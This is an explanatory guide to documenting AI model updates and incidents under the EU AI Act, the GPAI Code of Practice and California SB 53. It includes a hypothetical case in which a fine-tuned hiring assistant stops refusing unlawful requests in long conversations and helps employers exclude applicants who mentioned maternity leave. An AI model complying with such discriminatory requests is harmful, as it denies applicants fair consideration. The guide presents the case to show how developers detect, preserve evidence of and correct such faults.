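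Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Act defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. For a hiring tool, the plan might include running the same test applications every week and investigating any result below a declared minimum.

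If a provider has reason to think that its system doesn't comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

### Withdrawing a faulty version without losing the evidence

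A developer that has released a harmful update usually wants to restore the previous version at once. If a hiring tool handles 20,000 job applications a day, waiting three days for an authority to reply would put another 60,000 applications through the faulty version. But restoring the old version can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Article 73(6) leaves some doubt about whether the provider of a high-risk system may restore the old version after a serious incident but before informing the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* says the rule covers "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

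On a narrow reading, the rule restricts only investigations, so a provider could restore the old version as a corrective action without telling anyone first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on any such alteration before the authorities know. The broad reading is safer to follow and adds little work, because the provider only has to inform the authorities and doesn't need their permission. The notice should describe the planned change, since a report that mentions only the incident might not be enough.

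A provider can avoid most of the conflict between fixing a model and preserving evidence by saving a copy of the faulty version first. In the meantime, it can block access to that version, which stops the harm without altering anything. *Evidence Preservation*, a vendor's compliance guide, recommends capturing the system's state before or as it is stopped, using scripts that run automatically after a critical alert.

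The copy needs to include more than the weights:

- the system prompt, tools, filters and settings
- the versions of all supporting software
- the inputs and outputs involved in the incident, with the logs around them
- any documents or data that the system looked up at the time

The provider should also suspend automatic deletion of the relevant logs. According to act legal, evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered, short-lived and easy to overwrite by the time a provider hears of the problem.

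Storing a copy of a model's weights is rarely difficult. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Keeping the faulty version is harder for a vendor that builds its product on another company's model, because the vendor doesn't hold the weights and the supplier may retire that version within weeks. A contract can require the supplier to preserve it on request.

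A copy is useful only if it reproduces the fault, so the provider should rerun the original inputs on it before making other changes. This may take several attempts, because many models generate text partly at random. Some conditions can't be saved, such as the state of a customer's database when the fault occurred.

Latham & Watkins note that incident reports often trigger market-surveillance measures. A provider that reports an incident should therefore expect questions about its evidence within days.

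### General-purpose models

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to document a model when they put it on the market. They must update the documentation for relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model's market launch. An authority can then compare what the developer wrote about the model before and after an update.

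Signatories can record this information in the Code's Model Documentation Form or in their own format. Dastra's *Model Documentation Form* reproduces the opening fields, which include a unique identifier for the model, a list of its public versions and evidence of authenticity. For a downloadable model, that evidence could be a cryptographic hash, which is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. The form also covers the training process, the data and the computing power used.

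A company that builds on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must answer within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. They must also protect the documentation from unintended changes.

The safety chapter reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) places further duties on signatories with a systemic-risk model. For at least 10 years after market launch, they must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards and, as far as they know, of how it is built into AI systems. They must also track the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and be able to show them to the AI Office on request. Deciding that an update was too small to require a new Model Report seems to be a key decision, so a signatory should record its reasons.

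The Code also specifies what an incident file must contain. The initial report covers seven items, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

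The final report adds a root-cause analysis of the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It also adds patterns that monitoring has detected, such as a series of near misses. The developer must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. It must keep the incident information for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

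### What SB 53 requires, and what it leaves out

The only explicit retention rule in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to keep, for five years, information it redacts from a published document. The rule doesn't cover information the developer never included. A company that blacks out a cyberattack score in its transparency report must keep the score, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so if it instead writes a vaguer summary that leaves the score out.

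Large frontier developers also publish a justification when they make a material change to their frontier AI framework, and they send Cal OES confidential summaries on internal use. These records may show how the developers handle changes.

SB 53 does not require a developer to:

- record why it decided that an update was not substantial
- keep the test results behind that decision
- list its updates
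- save a copy of a model after a critical safety incident, or find the cause

SB 53 does not require an outside audit either. Legislators dropped a provision for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis.

SB 53's whistleblower rules can create a record where its reporting rules don't. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report suspected violations, update them monthly on its investigation, and normally share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter. If a safety tester complains that an update needed a new transparency report, the complaint and the company's replies may be the only written account of the decision not to publish one.

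A developer has good reason to write its own account of the change anyway. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a dated note written before the release is much better evidence of that than an explanation written after the attorney general begins an inquiry.

| Record | Minimum period | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years after market launch | Law |
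| Logs that the provider of a high-risk system controls | Six months | Law |
| Earlier documentation of a general-purpose model | Until 10 years after market launch | Code |
| Evaluations and safeguards of a systemic-risk model | 10 years after market launch | Code |
| Incident information on a systemic-risk model | Five years | Code |
| Information redacted from an SB 53 document | Five years | Law |
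| Reasons for not publishing a new SB 53 report | None | Good practice |

### A complete file for one faulty update

Suppose it is March 2028, the EU's rules for hiring systems apply, and neither law has changed since 2026. A large Californian developer that has signed the Code trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it worldwide. That amount of compute makes the model a systemic-risk model under the EU AI Act and a frontier model under SB 53. The developer also sells European employers a hiring assistant built on the model. The AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant because the same developer made them.

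The assistant is supposed to refuse unlawful requests, such as an instruction to remove every applicant who mentions maternity leave. The developer's plan for pre-determined changes allows fine-tuning every three months if the assistant still refuses at least 95% of such requests in testing. After one update, the refusal rate in long conversations falls from 97% to 89%. The main file would look like this:

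| Item | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Assistant 1.1 replaces 1.0, with model build 4.2-b in place of 4.2-a. The prompt, tools and filters are unchanged. A hash identifies each file. | Law for the system, Code for the model; good practice for the hashes |
| Change and reason | Fine-tuning on 60,000 conversations, because recruiters complained that the assistant lost track of their instructions. | Law for the change; likely request for the reason |
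| Compute | 48 million tokens and about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the original training. | Law |
| Tests before release | Signed on 1 March. No detectable fall in refusals. | Law; good practice for the margins of error |
| High-risk decision | 2 March: within the plan, so no new conformity assessment. | Likely request |
| Code decision | 2 March: not a material change, so no updated Model Report. | Code |
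| SB 53 decision | 2 March: not substantially modified, so no new transparency report. | Good practice |
| Release | 6 March, to all customers. | Likely request |
| First report | 14 March, 09:10: an employer in Germany reports that the assistant removed women who had mentioned maternity leave. | Likely request |
| Awareness | 14 March, 16:30: an engineer reproduces the fault. | Likely request |
| Evidence | 14 March, 17:00: staff block access, copy version 1.1 and suspend the deletion of logs. | Law for keeping the logs; good practice for the copy |
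| Notice to the AI Office | 14 March, 18:30: the developer describes the fault and the planned return to 1.0. | Law |
| Withdrawal | 14 March, 19:00: version 1.0 is back in service, and employers receive a first notice. | Law |
| Incident report | 16 March: an incomplete report, after logs show similar help at 31 employers in four EU countries. | Law and Code |
| Cause | The new examples rewarded following instructions late in a conversation, and none showed a late refusal. | Law and Code |
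| Fix and retest | Version 1.2 adds 3,000 examples of late refusals. It passes new tests on 4 April. | Law; good practice for using new test questions |

The file records the first complaint and when the engineer confirmed it, because an authority may disagree with the developer about when the developer became aware of the fault. The developer sent its incident report within two days of the complaint, not the confirmation, in case the fault counted as a widespread infringement.

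The signed test reports would contain these results. The margins are for 95% confidence.

| Test and date | Version 1.0 | New version | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful requests refused, single questions, 1 March | 972 of 1,000 | 1.1: 968 of 1,000 | −0.4 (±1.5) |
| Unlawful requests refused, long conversations, 15 March | 970 of 1,000 | 1.1: 890 of 1,000 | −8.0 (±2.2) |
| Weapons and cyberattack requests refused, long conversations, 15 March | 495 of 500 | 1.1: 493 of 500 | −0.4 (±1.4) |
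| Unlawful requests refused, new long conversations, 4 April | 968 of 1,000 | 1.2: 965 of 1,000 | −0.3 (±1.6) |
| Lawful requests wrongly refused, 4 April | 40 of 1,000 | 1.2: 46 of 1,000 | +0.6 (±1.8) |

The first test was large enough, but it tested only single questions, and recruiters rarely ask the assistant just one. The fall from 97% to 89% means that the assistant went along with 11% of unlawful requests instead of 3%. The developer restored version 1.0 before running the 15 March tests on the preserved copy, so no applicant was exposed to the faulty version while engineers studied it. The last test checks that the developer didn't fix the problem by making the assistant refuse too much.

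The developer then has to revisit its three decisions of 2 March. It should leave the original records unchanged and add dated corrections, because a file that someone has quietly rewritten is weak evidence.

In its plan for the high-risk system, the developer promised a refusal rate of at least 95% but didn't mention conversation length. The developer could argue that version 1.1 had passed the test. An authority could reply, more convincingly, that the plan never covered an assistant that refuses only 89% of unlawful requests in ordinary use. The developer therefore records that version 1.1 was probably a substantial modification. Returning to version 1.0 needs no new assessment, because the developer originally assessed that version. Version 1.2 gets a new assessment, because the original plan relied on a test that couldn't detect this fault.

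The Code lists a serious incident involving the model as one of the grounds for updating the Model Report, so the developer updates it. The results for weapons and cyberattacks support the report's earlier conclusions about those risks.

For SB 53, the developer stands by its decision not to publish a new transparency report. The tests detected no change in refusals related to catastrophic risk, and the model's intended uses and restrictions are the same. The fault isn't a critical safety incident, since nobody was injured and the model didn't deceive its developer. But the developer should admit in the correction that on 2 March it hadn't yet tested weapons requests in long conversations. Although the decision turned out to be defensible, the developer had less evidence for it at the time than it thought.

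Smaller developers won't have the staff to compile a file this long after every update. For most updates, the entries up to the release would fit on one page, and the developer would need the rest only if something went wrong. The template framework from METR (2025) has separate sections for record keeping, incident readiness and a changelog, which is a sensible way to prepare for both routine updates and incidents.

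### What users and deployers need to be told

A complete file doesn't help a recruiter who never sees it. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term *update opacity* for cases where a system gives a different output for the same input after an update, and its users can't tell why. Sometimes nobody has recorded an explanation. In other cases, one exists but is hidden in a technical document or is too detailed to use in the time available.

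The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's expected accuracy, any pre-determined changes and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups. If an update makes those statements wrong, the provider has to correct them. It must also tell deployers about corrective action where applicable. But the Act doesn't require the provider to notify the system's daily users about every update.

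Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold for announcing updates works as follows. The provider measures several aspects of the system at launch and again after each update. It then calculates the total distance from the launch version, for example by adding up the changes and ignoring whether they are rises or falls:

D = |change in measure 1| + |change in measure 2| + …

If D exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the provider tells users. Because the comparison is always with the launch version, a series of small updates can eventually trigger a notice.

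Suppose the hiring assistant's developer uses three measures and a threshold of 5 points. Before releasing version 1.1, it finds that refusals have fallen by 0.4 points, correct instruction-following has risen by 3, and accuracy for older applicants has fallen by 1. The changes total 4.4 points, so it sends no notice. If its tests had covered long conversations, where refusals fell by 8 points rather than 0.4, the total would have been 12 and the rule would have required a notice.

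The total also gives improvements and declines equal weight, though Ferrario and Hatherley allow providers to give declines more. If the developer counted declines double, the first total would be 5.8 and recruiters would get a notice after all. Because the choice of weights and threshold can determine whether a notice is sent, the developer should record who made that choice and why.

The main example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves slightly and no new conformity assessment is due. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations flip more often in borderline cases.

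Doctors in this situation don't have time to read a changelog, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short on-screen banner, with wording such as "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Tapping it would show which recommendations changed, for whom and in which direction. Hospital managers would get a structured summary, and auditors the full record with the validation results.

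The same division would suit the hiring assistant after the incident:

| Audience | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Recruiters | Between 6 and 14 March, the assistant may have helped to exclude applicants unlawfully. Recheck shortlists from those days. |
| Employers | Which of their conversations were affected, which version is running now, and how refusals changed. |
| AI Office and auditors | The full file, including the test reports, the preserved copy and the corrected decisions. |

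The developer should also help employers to identify the applicants who were wrongly excluded, because an employer can't reconsider them otherwise.

Ferrario and Hatherley want each notice to be traceable, so that the provider can show who received it. In one version of the stroke example, a junior doctor unaware of the update keeps observing a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that its system stayed within its assessed limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at the start, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

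An acknowledged notice would fill that gap in the record, but it could also be used to shift blame onto the doctor. Someone who taps "OK" on a banner during an emergency may not have understood it. A provider that relies on such notices should test whether users behave differently after seeing them, and keep the results in the file too.
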